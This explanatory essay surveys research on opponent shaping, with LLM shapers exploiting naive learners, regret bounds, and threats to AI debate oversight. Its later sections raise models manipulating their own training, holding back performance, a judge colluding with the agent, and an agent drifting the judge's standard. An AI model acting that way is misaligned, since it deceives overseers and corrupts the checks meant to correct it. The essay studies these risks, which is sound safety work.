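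### Why the learner scored only 0.10

In Chicken, the shaper won by committing first to always driving straight. The learner's best reply was then to swerve, for a payoff of 1, because crashing would have given it -5.

The prisoner's dilemma is different, because the learner could have secured 1 by defecting in every round. The shaper outscores the learner only when it defects and the learner cooperates, so the gap of 3.86 between their scores means that this happened in at least 96% of the rounds. If the learner had averaged at least 1, no shaper could have averaged more than 3⅔. ShapeLLM's 3.96 therefore goes beyond extortion, which always leaves the victim with some reason to cooperate, and the learner had stopped improving.

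Over the course of training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally withdrew most of what was left. The learner may have got stuck because by then it hardly ever tried defecting, and a model trained on its own moves can't learn the value of a move it doesn't make. Another experiment in the paper makes this plausible. When the prompt listed the moves in reverse order, both models cooperated about 99% of the time at the start, and some pairs never changed until the researchers added a reward for varying their moves.

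The learner's settings can't be the whole explanation, since naive learners with the same settings did learn to defect against each other. A more direct test would be to freeze the trained shaper and keep training the learner while making it defect occasionally. If the learner's score returned to 1, the exploitation would last only as long as the learner failed to explore. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not report such a test. Some learning rules are guaranteed to avoid long-run losses of this kind, but PPO is not.

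The matching pennies result needs a similar qualification. A learner that chose heads or tails at random would have broken even, but this one lost nearly every round, so its moves must have become predictable. It was also unusually slow to learn. For this game the researchers had cut the learners' learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, because at the usual rate naive pairs settled into fixed patterns instead of playing randomly. The researchers also tuned several of the shaper's settings for each game but left most of the learner's at their defaults.

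The effect is robust within these conditions. The shaper scored at least 3.95 in the prisoner's dilemma against learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. When the prompt gave the payoffs as a table, exploitation was weaker but still clear, with the shaper scoring 3.50 and the learner 0.53.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested whether the shaper's extra information could explain its success. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. That learner gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It seemed to gain in Chicken, but the advantage moved to the other player when the researchers changed the letters for the other player's moves. Because they cleared the count after every episode, the test rules out extra information within an episode as the explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of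 the shaper's longer memory from that of its longer training horizon.

The paper acknowledges that its experiments used only one small model, in games with two moves per player, and that the players couldn't talk to each other. The experiments don't show whether language would make shaping easier, since a model could make promises or threats, or harder, since the other model could ask questions.

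### Evidence from larger models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* studies some of these questions with larger models and richer games. In one game, two players divide hats, books and balls, and each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player. Each player names the amount it wants, and if the two ask for more than there is, the items are divided in proportion to their requests. When an item is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, it yields 10 points in total if the player who values it less leaves it to the other. If both ask for all of it, each gets half and the total is only 5.5. Both players can score more by taking turns giving way. Another game adds private information and lets the players exchange messages before they make their proposals.

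Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy in every game tested, although their earlier training had given them cooperative habits. The greedy models could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which cooperated more than was in its interest when set to low reasoning effort. GPT-OSS-120B wasn't training during the games, so this is exploitation of a fixed model.

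The researchers trained models with Advantage Alignment, then froze one and let a naive learner train against it. The learner did not find a way to exploit the frozen model and moved towards cooperation. This is more direct evidence that such an agent can influence a learner than the earlier matches, in which all the agents were frozen. Once trained, the model needs only the information a player would normally see.

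This result extends cooperative shaping to larger models and to games with messages. The evidence that one language model can exploit another by influencing its weight updates still comes from experiments on the 2-billion-parameter model.

### When shapers disagree about what is fair

Most of the evidence that mutual extortion turns into cooperation comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone can agree on what cooperation means. Many real situations have several cooperative outcomes that favour different sides. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) argues that LOLA and similar methods fail in such cases.

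Their simplest example is a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If they choose differently, both get nothing:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4. Stravinsky gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two. Each choice follows from a reasonable principle of fairness, and the payoffs don't determine which principle to use.

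Suppose two companies train their agents separately. One agent learns that fairness means maximizing the total payoff, and the other learns that it means helping the worse-off player. When they meet, each insists on its own concert and both get 0 every time, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. Punishing defection can make this worse, because each agent may treat the other's idea of a fair deal as defection. Stastny and colleagues found such failures with LOLA and with a form of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a chosen standard of fairness and punishes departures from it.

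*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same point about two classic rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have got. Both rules select the coin toss in the concert game, but in other games they select different outcomes. An agent that follows one rule can then look like an exploiter to an agent that follows the other, even when both agents know all the payoffs.

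The crashes between M-FOS and SHAPER in Chicken show that shaping can end badly for both agents when two shapers meet. Chicken has two equilibria, each of which favours one driver. The pressure that moves two extortioners towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't determine which of these unequal outcomes they should accept.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues train agents that can follow more than one standard of fairness and switch when the other side won't accept the first. In their experiments, this made cooperation much more common. But a flexible agent can lose out to an inflexible one. In the concert game, if the player who prefers Bach will accept either concert and the other will accept only Stravinsky, they always go to Stravinsky, and the flexible player gets 2 instead of 4. An agent that accepts only its preferred concert avoids this, but it gets nothing when the other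 player is equally inflexible.

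## Which learning rules can be steered, and by how much?

The experiments so far show what particular shapers did to particular learners. Game theorists have asked more generally how much the best possible shaper could get from a learner that meets some basic standard of competence. The answer depends mainly on how the learner uses its record of past rounds.

### Regret

Suppose a shaper and a learner play the same game for T rounds. After each round, the learner finds out what each of its actions would have paid against the shaper's move. Its external regret is what it lost by not sticking to the best single action throughout:

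external regret = (total from the best single action, given the shaper's actual moves) − (the learner's actual total)

Swap regret sets a higher standard. Looking back, the learner may replace each action it used with some other action, for example Mid in every round where it played Right, and leave the remaining rounds as they were. Its swap regret is the gain from the best set of replacements. Three rounds are enough to show the difference:

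| Round | Left pays | Mid pays | Right pays | Learner plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Left |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Left |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Right |

The learner's total is 2. Playing Left in every round would also have earned 2, and either of the other two actions would have earned less, so the external regret is 0. But replacing Right with Mid would have added a point in round 3 without changing rounds 1 and 2, so the swap regret is 1.

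A no-regret learner is one whose average external regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the shaper does. A no-swap-regret learner meets the same condition for swap regret.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that a learning rule needs randomness to guarantee low regret. If a rule is deterministic, such as always playing the action with the best record so far, an opponent can predict the learner's next action and give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. Multiplicative weights, a standard solution, plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × the action's total payoff so far), where η is a step size. With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen η, its average regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.021.

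Achieving low swap regret takes more bookkeeping than achieving ordinary low regret. A construction by Blum and Mansour runs a separate copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action. The copy for Right gives most weight to the rounds in which the learner was likely to play Right, and learns which actions would have done better in those rounds.

Deng and colleagues also use a third property, called mean-based. A mean-based learner almost never plays an action whose total payoff is far below the leading action's. More exactly, there is a small number γ, shrinking as T grows, such that any action more than γT points behind another gets a probability of at most γ. Multiplicative weights is mean-based. With a step size of 0.01, it gives an action 500 points behind the leader less than a hundredth of the leader's probability.

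### What a shaper can always secure

Deng and colleagues prove that a shaper can average almost its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The shaper plays its best commitment in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner strictly prefers the reply the shaper wants. Every other reply then earns the learner less, and a learner with little regret can't choose those replies often.

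The game of Up and Down from the first section shows the trade-off. The row player gets its Stackelberg value of 3⅔ by playing Up a third of the time, but the column player is then indifferent between Right and Left. Suppose the column player is a learner whose average regret is 0.005 a round:

| Share of Up | Cost to the learner of each Left | Left is at most | Shaper averages at least |
|---|---|---|---|
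| 35% | 0.05 | 10% of rounds | 3.45 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 2.5% of rounds | 3.55 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1% of rounds | 3.48 |

As the learner's regret shrinks, the shaper can play Up closer to a third of the time and bring its average payoff closer to 3⅔. The shaper needs to know the learner's payoffs, but not the learner's algorithm. The proof also assumes that the learner has no redundant actions, where an action is redundant if some mixture of the learner's other actions always does at least as well.

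When the shaper plays Up 40% of the time, a learner that always plays Right gets 0.8 a round, less than the 1 it would get at the Nash equilibrium of Down and Left. The learner still has no regret, because regret is calculated with the shaper's moves held fixed. A no-regret learner can therefore end up worse off than at equilibrium.

### When the shaper can get no more

Deng and colleagues found three conditions, any one of which prevents the shaper from averaging more than its Stackelberg value in the long run.

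In a constant-sum game, a no-regret learner secures at least its equilibrium payoff on average, so the shaper can't average more than its own equilibrium payoff.

A learner with no swap regret also keeps the shaper from earning much more than the Stackelberg value. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Left, Left must have been close to the best reply to the shaper's average play in those rounds, since otherwise the learner would have gained by swapping Left for another action. The shaper therefore did about as well in those rounds as if it had committed to that average mixture and the learner had replied with Left, and no such commitment is worth more than the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to the rounds for each of the learner's other actions.

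Finally, a no-regret learner has no swap regret if it has only two actions. Swap regret considers three changes to its play: replacing the first action with the second, replacing the second with the first, or exchanging the two. Either single replacement amounts to playing one action throughout, which external regret already covers. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the two replacements, so external regret bounds it too.

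The column player in Up and Down has two actions, so no plan can average more than 3⅔ against a no-regret learner in that game. The shaper gets only 2 at the Nash equilibrium, though, so it still gains a good deal by steering. Low swap regret limits what a shaper can gain, but it doesn't keep play at the equilibrium.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

With three actions, a learner can have no external regret and still lose heavily to a shaper that changes its strategy at the right moment. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, in which the shaper picks the row and its payoff comes first:

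| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(In the proof, the 0.01 is a small number that depends on how closely the learner follows its record.)

The shaper would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but no commitment achieves this. If the shaper plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the shaper gets −2. If it plays Bottom between about 1% and 50% of the time, the learner's best reply is Right, but the shaper's losses from Top at least cancel its gains from Bottom. If it plays Bottom less often than that, the learner prefers Left, and the shaper gets 0. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

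Now let the shaper play Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. These are the totals that each action would have earned:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Has been playing Left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Switches to Right |
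| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | Has played Right since the switch |

The shaper gets nothing while the learner plays Left, then 2 points in each of the last 495 rounds. Its total is 990 points, an average of 0.99 per round, in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0.

The shaper loses nothing in the first half, because the learner has come to rely on Left. Meanwhile, Mid accumulates large losses. Mid is the best reply to Bottom, but recovering those losses takes the whole second half. Real mean-based learners switch more gradually than this one, so the shaper loses a little around each change. Deng and colleagues prove that the shaper's losses become negligible in a long game and that its total payoff still approaches T.

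The learner's total is 0, and no single action played throughout would have earned more, so it has no external regret. Its swap regret is 495, because switching to Mid would have earned it one more point in every round in which it played Right. This is the three-round example on a larger scale.

A no-swap-regret learner would escape. Hartline explains that when such a learner switches to Right, it starts collecting fresh evidence about the rounds in which it plays Right. In those rounds Mid is worth 1 point and Right is worth 0, so the learner soon moves to Mid, regardless of how Mid did in earlier rounds. The shaper then loses 2 points a round while it keeps playing Bottom.

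The two-phase plan works against every mean-based learner, and the shaper doesn't have to watch the learner's moves, because only the running totals matter. Deng and colleagues therefore treat steering as a navigation problem. The totals are the learner's coordinates on a map, and in each region a different one of the learner's actions has the highest total. Each of the shaper's actions moves the learner in a known direction. In the example, the path runs through Left's region into Right's, and the game ends as the path reaches the border with Mid's.

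Hartline traces the idea to auction research. Braverman and others showed in 2018 that a seller facing a buyer with a mean-based bidding rule can extract essentially all of the item's value to the buyer. The best fixed price would leave the buyer some of that value.

### How much protection low swap regret gives

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues proved the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022). If a learning rule has a swap regret of R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a shaper can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the whole run. So if a rule's swap regret keeps growing in proportion to T, some shaper can exploit it indefinitely. But the proof builds the game around the rule's weakness, so a learner with high swap regret isn't necessarily exploitable in the game it is playing. The constructed game may also give the shaper 2ᴺ actions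 if the learner has N.

Even a learner that has the guarantee may take a long time to benefit from it. Hartline gives an example along these lines:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The shaper's Stackelberg value is 0, because any use of Up makes Right the better reply. But when the shaper plays Up, the learner loses only 0.01 by playing Left instead of Right. Suppose the learner uses multiplicative weights with a step size suited to 10,000 rounds of payoffs between 0 and 1, and the shaper always plays Up. By the last round, the learner still plays Left with a probability of about 30%, and the shaper has averaged 0.40 per round. The learner's average regret is only 0.004. A shaper can gain the most when the learner's mistakes reduce the learner's payoff only slightly but raise the shaper's payoff a lot.

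### Learners without a guarantee

Some experimental results in earlier sections far exceed these limits. The ShapeLLM shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained won 0.99 a round at matching pennies, a constant-sum game whose Stackelberg value is 0. The shaper won when both players showed heads or both showed tails, and these two outcomes were equally frequent. If the learner had shown heads in every round against the same moves, it would have broken even, so its regret was about 0.99 a round.

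No shaper could keep winning 0.99 a round in matching pennies against a no-regret learner. Whatever the shaper does, either always showing heads or always showing tails would at least break even in hindsight, so the learner's average payoff over a long run must be close to zero or higher. The learner could lose 0.99 a round for a while only if it had won about as much before. Results above the theoretical limit are therefore evidence of the learner's weakness as much as the shaper's skill.

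In ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns exactly one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Each act of cooperation therefore adds one point of regret. The learner cooperated at least 96% of the time, so its regret grew by an average of at least 0.96 points per round.

This example also shows a drawback of external regret as a standard. A learner with no regret over single moves has to defect almost always, even against tit-for-tat, where cooperating would score higher. This is because external regret holds the other player's moves fixed and so ignores the retaliation that a defection provokes. One can avoid this by treating a whole episode as a single round and a policy for the episode as a single action. Cooperation can then be the best reply, and a shaper can extort a learner that has no regret. A learner with no regret by this standard would still have held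 the ShapeLLM shaper to the 3⅔ worked out earlier, below the 3.96 it scored.

Ordinary policy-gradient learners, including the PPO learners in these experiments, lack two things that regret guarantees usually require.

One is continued exploration, without which a learner can get stuck, as ShapeLLM's opponent may have done. Hartline describes how a learner that sees only the payoffs of its own moves can keep regret low. The learner picks a random action in a small fraction of rounds and divides each payoff by the probability of choosing the action that produced it, so that payoffs from rarely tried actions count for more.

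The other is a step size that suits the length of the game. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, work out what happens in matching pennies when a learner uses multiplicative weights with a fixed step size η. The shaper simply alternates between heads and tails. After every second round the learner's totals are level, so it plays both sides equally and the next round is even on average. That round tips the learner towards the side that would just have won, and then the shaper switches. The shaper gains tanh(η) in every second round, which gives these averages:

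| Step size η | Shaper's average gain per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |

The gain never fades while η stays fixed, so a no-regret learner has to use smaller steps in longer games. Very small steps are costly too, because the learner then takes longer to abandon bad actions. For zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1, Assos and colleagues' results limit the shaper's total gain above the value of the game to

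ln(m)/η + ηT/2

where m is the number of the learner's actions. The first term covers slow learning and the second overreaction. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and η = 0.01, the limit is 119 points, or about 0.012 a round.

These calculations are for multiplicative weights, and the constants would differ for a neural network trained with PPO. But they may partly explain M-FOS's steady winnings at matching pennies, since its opponent also learned with a fixed step size.

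### Private information and sequences of moves

The link between swap regret and safety holds for games in which each player picks an action from a list. It has to be modified for Bayesian games, where the learner privately observes some context before it acts, and for extensive-form games, where players move in sequence, as in poker, bargaining or a debate.

Mansour and colleagues show that in some Bayesian games, a shaper can earn more than its Stackelberg value, by an amount that grows in proportion to T, even when the learner runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each context.

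The learner is really choosing a plan that covers every context, and its behaviour in each context separately doesn't determine which plans it is mixing. Suppose a learner accepts an offer half the time in each of two contexts. It might be switching between "always accept" and "never accept", or between "accept only in the first context" and "accept only in the second". Replacing one of these plans with a better one has different effects in the two cases, so there are several ways to define swap regret.

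*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines profile swap regret, which marks the exact boundary between learning rules that can be steered and those that can't. Profile swap regret is zero if the average joint record of both players' choices can be split into parts, in each of which the learner used a single mixed plan that was a best reply to a single strategy of the shaper. Otherwise, it measures how far the best available split falls short.

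A learner stops a shaper from beating its Stackelberg value in the long run if and only if it keeps its profile swap regret low. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for this, whose total regret grows only as the square root of T. Computing the profile swap regret of a finished game is NP-hard, though, so it may be impossible in practice to measure exactly how low the learner has kept it.

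### Finding the best plan is hard

A shaper may know that a learner is exploitable and still be unable to compute the best way to exploit it. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that finding a near-optimal plan is NP-hard in general-sum games, where the players' interests aren't strictly opposed. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a plan in every such game whose payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best plan's, even when given the learner's exact rule and payoffs.

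Assos and colleagues had proved a weaker result for a learner that always plays the action with the best record, and later work covered multiplicative weights. The new theorem applies to any mean-based learner whose probabilities follow a fixed rule, provided its tolerance γ shrinks fast enough. It also holds when the shaper can randomise, so randomising does not make the best long-term plan easy to compute, even though it does so for the best single commitment.

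The proof turns a hard network problem, finding a large set of points with no two linked, into a game. Each point becomes an opportunity that the shaper must first set up and later exploit. Setting up two linked points makes other actions attractive to the learner, and these reduce the shaper's reward. Anyone who could find a near-optimal plan could therefore find a large set of unlinked points.

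The theorem gives any particular learner little protection. It covers only plans close to the optimum, and a shaper can do a lot of damage with a worse plan. In the game with Top and Bottom, a plan with a single switch gained almost a point a round. The theorem also proves only that every efficient method fails on some games. The games in the proof get larger as the number of rounds grows, whereas a given learner plays one game, which may be small or have an obvious weakness. A shaper can also search by trial and error, as M-FOS and SHAPER did, and keep whatever works.

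In zero-sum games, the shaper can plan easily but has less to gain. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if the shaper plays its best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round, its total payoff falls short of the best possible total by at most the learner's regret bound.

### Several learners at once

A shaper that faces several learners may be unable to secure even its Stackelberg value. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example in which two learners each earn a point if they choose Top and Left or Bottom and Right. The shaper has only one action, so it can't influence them, and it earns a point only when they choose Bottom and Right. If the learners start with Top and Left, they stay there without regret, and the shaper gets 0. Its Stackelberg value is 1, because the usual definition assumes that the learners play the equilibrium that is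 best for the shaper.

The shaper can't even count on the payoff from the learners' worst Nash equilibrium. In an example from D'Andrea with slightly different payoffs for the shaper, two learners cycle through three pairs of actions, and neither has any regret. The shaper averages −⅓, although every Nash equilibrium between the learners would give it at least 0. It can still secure a lower benchmark that allows for correlation between the learners' actions.

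Having several learners can also create a new weakness. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show that learners that each have no swap regret may still be manipulable as a group. They call a group manipulable if, for some goal, a shaper can do better by varying its play over time than by repeating the best fixed mixture against them.

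In their example, a shaper and two learners each pick 0 or 1 in every round. Each learner earns a point for matching the shaper, and the shaper earns a point when the two learners pick different numbers. The learners use the same no-swap-regret algorithm, so they always have the same probability p of playing 1, but they draw their actions independently. Their picks therefore differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half.

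If the shaper alternates between 0 and 1, their counts never differ by more than one. The learners stay very close to p = ½, and the shaper averages almost exactly 0.5.

No fixed mixture does as well. If the shaper favours one number, both learners learn to play it, and they agree more often. If the shaper tosses a fair coin, one number is typically ahead by about √t after t tosses. The learners' step size is large enough for this lead to shift both of them in the same direction, so they disagree less than half the time.

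Collina and colleagues prove a gap of only about 0.00001 a round because their proof uses loose bounds. In long games a fair coin earns the shaper about 0.485, so the actual gain from alternating is roughly 0.015. This is still small, but it doesn't shrink as the game gets longer, and neither learner could detect it by checking its own regret.

Learners that shared private random numbers could act as a single player, and low swap regret for that player would then be enough. For learners without shared randomness, Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that keep every learner's swap regret low and leave the shaper with no lasting gain from varying its play. In each round, all the learners compute the same Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game, built from their payoffs and the shaper's past moves, and each plays its part. They need to know one another's payoffs but not the shaper's. A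 learner can also monitor its own payoffs for signs that another has abandoned the scheme, and switch to an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm if it finds them.

The drawback is having to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for games in general. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. They take any two-player game, let the learners play it, and add a shaper whose payoff for each action equals what one of the learners would gain by changing its move. The shaper sees the learners' current probabilities before it acts, so it gains whenever they are not at equilibrium. Learners that kept the shaper's gains close to zero would therefore have to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, and doing this efficiently for every game would contradict a standard assumption in complexity theory.

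Learning rules that resist steering can be easier to find in games with more structure. For repeated single-item auctions, where the seller's only aim is revenue, researchers had already found efficient bidding rules for several buyers that leave the seller no lasting gain over running the best single-round auction every time.

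## What equilibrium is an oversight protocol meant to reach, and what does that assume about learning?

The equilibrium defence of an oversight protocol concerns where training should end up, whereas regret guarantees describe how well a learner does over the course of training. Researchers have developed this defence most fully for AI debate.

### Debate as a training game

In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue about a question and a judge picks the winner. Whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

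Debate is meant to settle questions that the judge couldn't answer alone. Suppose a model has written a large change to a program, and its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value. The first model cites a library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge now only has to check a version number. If a capable opponent can always reduce a false claim to a check this simple, a debater who lies will lose, so honesty is the best strategy for both.

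*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines a debate as truth-promoting if every Nash equilibrium between the debaters produces an accurate answer. Because the game is zero-sum, each debater gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so the two can't get stuck in one that is worse for both, as players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can.

Whether the equilibria are honest depends on the rules. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the question is whether every feature on a list is present, and each argument reveals one feature. Suppose there are ten features, all present, and each debater may reveal five. The judge initially gives each feature a 50% chance of being present. An honest debater reveals five of them, while the opponent reveals only irrelevant features. The judge then puts the chance that the other five are all present at 1 in 32, so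 both debaters do best by answering "1 in 32", although the true answer is yes. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal.

Kovařík and Carey treat the judge as a parameter of this game rather than a player, but they suggest modelling a judge who asks questions as an extra player with a fixed strategy. Their definition therefore doesn't cover a judge whose standards change in response to the debaters.

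### What the safety case claims about training

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a hypothetical AI company that uses debate to train an agent for AI research. Its four main claims are that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, that debaters at such an equilibrium rarely give wrong answers, that the error rate stays low during deployment, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

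The equilibrium is between model weights, not between moves in a single debate. Neither debater could noticeably raise its average payoff over all debates by having different weights. The argument that training gets there has three parts:

1. An efficient pair of models at an approximate global equilibrium exists. The developer would need to prove this, including that the second debater needs only a polynomial factor more computation than the first.
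2. Training has converged to a local equilibrium. The evidence would be that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look reasonable.
3. This local equilibrium is also an approximate global one. The evidence here is weak. Algorithms can efficiently solve leader-follower games that are small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is not such a game.

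Diminishing returns are poor evidence of equilibrium if a participant is shaping. In the matching game from earlier, where agent 2 was rewarded only for copying agent 1's number, a LOLA agent with a look-ahead rate of 1 settled at (1, 1). Its reward stopped changing there, yet it could have gained half a point by moving to 0 while agent 2 stayed at 1. A more direct test is to freeze every participant but one and check whether that one can improve its reward.

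Buhl and colleagues discuss several ways training could miss the global equilibrium. It might get stuck in a local minimum, or a model might use knowledge of its own training to manipulate how its weights change. They also assume that models do not hold back during training, which is a separate problem from steering. They do not discuss a debater that changes the judge under this claim.

The judge in the sketch is a model that simulates human judgment. To limit its systematic errors, Buhl and colleagues require that the human judgments be close enough to the truth and that the simulation be close enough to the human judgments. They expect random errors to average out over training, but they worry that the judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. A judge can also meet both requirements when training starts and fail them later, so a developer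 who retrains the judge would have to keep checking.

Learning also continues after release. The models keep debating the agent's answers and actions, and the developer regularly retrains them with the same reward function. With a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned one would grow only as the square root of the number of decisions. If debate leaves a constant rate of errors, the shortfall from those errors grows in proportion to the number of decisions, which is one reason the sketch is limited to settings where individual mistakes do little harm.

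This use of online training assumes that the reward function stays the same. If the developer also updated the judge on deployment debates, the agent's behaviour could influence the standard used to correct it. The agent could then score well by the judge's current standard while that standard drifted away from the truth.

### Prover-estimator debate

Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) designed this protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to address the obfuscated arguments problem, a weakness of earlier recursive debates.

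Suppose a debater, Alice, claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so he can't refute her.

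In the new protocol, Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. If Alice makes ten subclaims and one is false, he can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice then picks a subclaim to examine further. She can't locate the false one either, so she will usually pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Since her reward from these rounds depends on the size of Bob's errors, she gains very little.

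Each round also checks whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Let p be the probability he gave the current claim in the previous round. The protocol draws answers to the new subclaims from his new probabilities, and m is 1 if those answers make the current claim true and 0 if they don't. Alice's reward is

ρ⁻ᵏ × a × (m − p)

and Bob's is the negative of this. Alice sets a to 1 if she thinks p was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The level k counts down to 0, where a human judgment replaces m. If p was 0.3 but Bob's new probabilities imply 0.5, Alice gains 0.2ρ⁻ᵏ on average by choosing a = 1. With ρ above 1, later rounds count for more. An honest Alice can therefore recover whatever she lost while Bob's false estimates were still consistent with each other.

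The number ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to mistakes. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the mistakes are correlated. Take a claim that most of 99 studies support a drug:

| Alice's argument | Mistakes needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 of the 66 | 3.9 |
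| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 1 of the 99 | 99 |

The guarantee for honest provers requires both stability and provability. Provability means that some policy available to Alice correctly answers the question and every subclaim in the argument. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Bob can still defeat false claims on average, so the protocol becomes less useful without becoming less safe.

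An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The 2026 version corrects this by limiting each subclaim's overall chance of error.

### Why the prover leads

The guarantee applies at an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. She commits to a policy, Bob finds a near-best reply, and her policy earns close to the highest payoff possible given how Bob will reply. If the argument is provable and stable on nearly all questions, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε.

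Alice has to lead because Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix her policy before proving that a good Bob exists. They start Bob with uniform probabilities, look for any test by which Alice could tell his probabilities from the true answers, correct the error it reveals, and repeat. This takes a limited number of corrections, so the resulting Bob doesn't need much more computation than Alice, provided each claim has only a few subclaims. But nobody could actually carry out these corrections, because they use the true answers, so the proof doesn't show that training will find such a Bob.

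For practical training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always learns from debates against a near-best reply. Fiez and colleagues' leader-follower method uses the same order. Leading gives Alice no advantage at equilibrium, because the game is zero-sum. However, an estimator that falls behind might be exploitable, as slow learners were when M-FOS played them at matching pennies.

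The theorem also requires training to get very close to equilibrium. Suppose ρ is 4, the debate has three levels below the original question, and ε is 1%, so that Alice is right more than 95% of the time. An honest Alice earns 1/4⁴, or about 0.004. Each debater's payoff must be within 1% of that amount (about 0.00004) of the best it could get, and provability and stability may each fail on at most 1 question in 25,600. A shaper wouldn't need to gain much to take training outside these limits.

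Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked, since her payoff falls below a known threshold if she can't find suitable arguments. This test works only if the judge's standard stays fixed, because a judge that has learned to accept more of Alice's final claims would also raise her payoff.

### Honesty whatever the opponent does

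*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the leader-follower guarantee with a stronger one. In its protocol, Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

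If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when most don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. Bob therefore has about a 26% chance of finding a false one by picking at random, without knowing which they are. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he catches a lie in at least one of every 64 debates on average, so Alice is unlikely to go undetected over many debates. Checking every branch of a three-level argument with 99 subclaims at each step would take about 970,000 judgments.

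Honesty is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best policy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues say this is much easier to train for than a Stackelberg equilibrium, though they report no experiments.

Dominance alone doesn't prevent shaping. Defection is dominant in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, yet LOLA agents learn to cooperate when the game is repeated. The protection here comes from the fact that an honest Alice who can solve the subproblems wins every debate, so she can't do better by steering Bob. Bob could stop punishing her lies, but he can't make the reward for lying higher than the reward for honesty. This holds only if the judge is right about the final subclaim.

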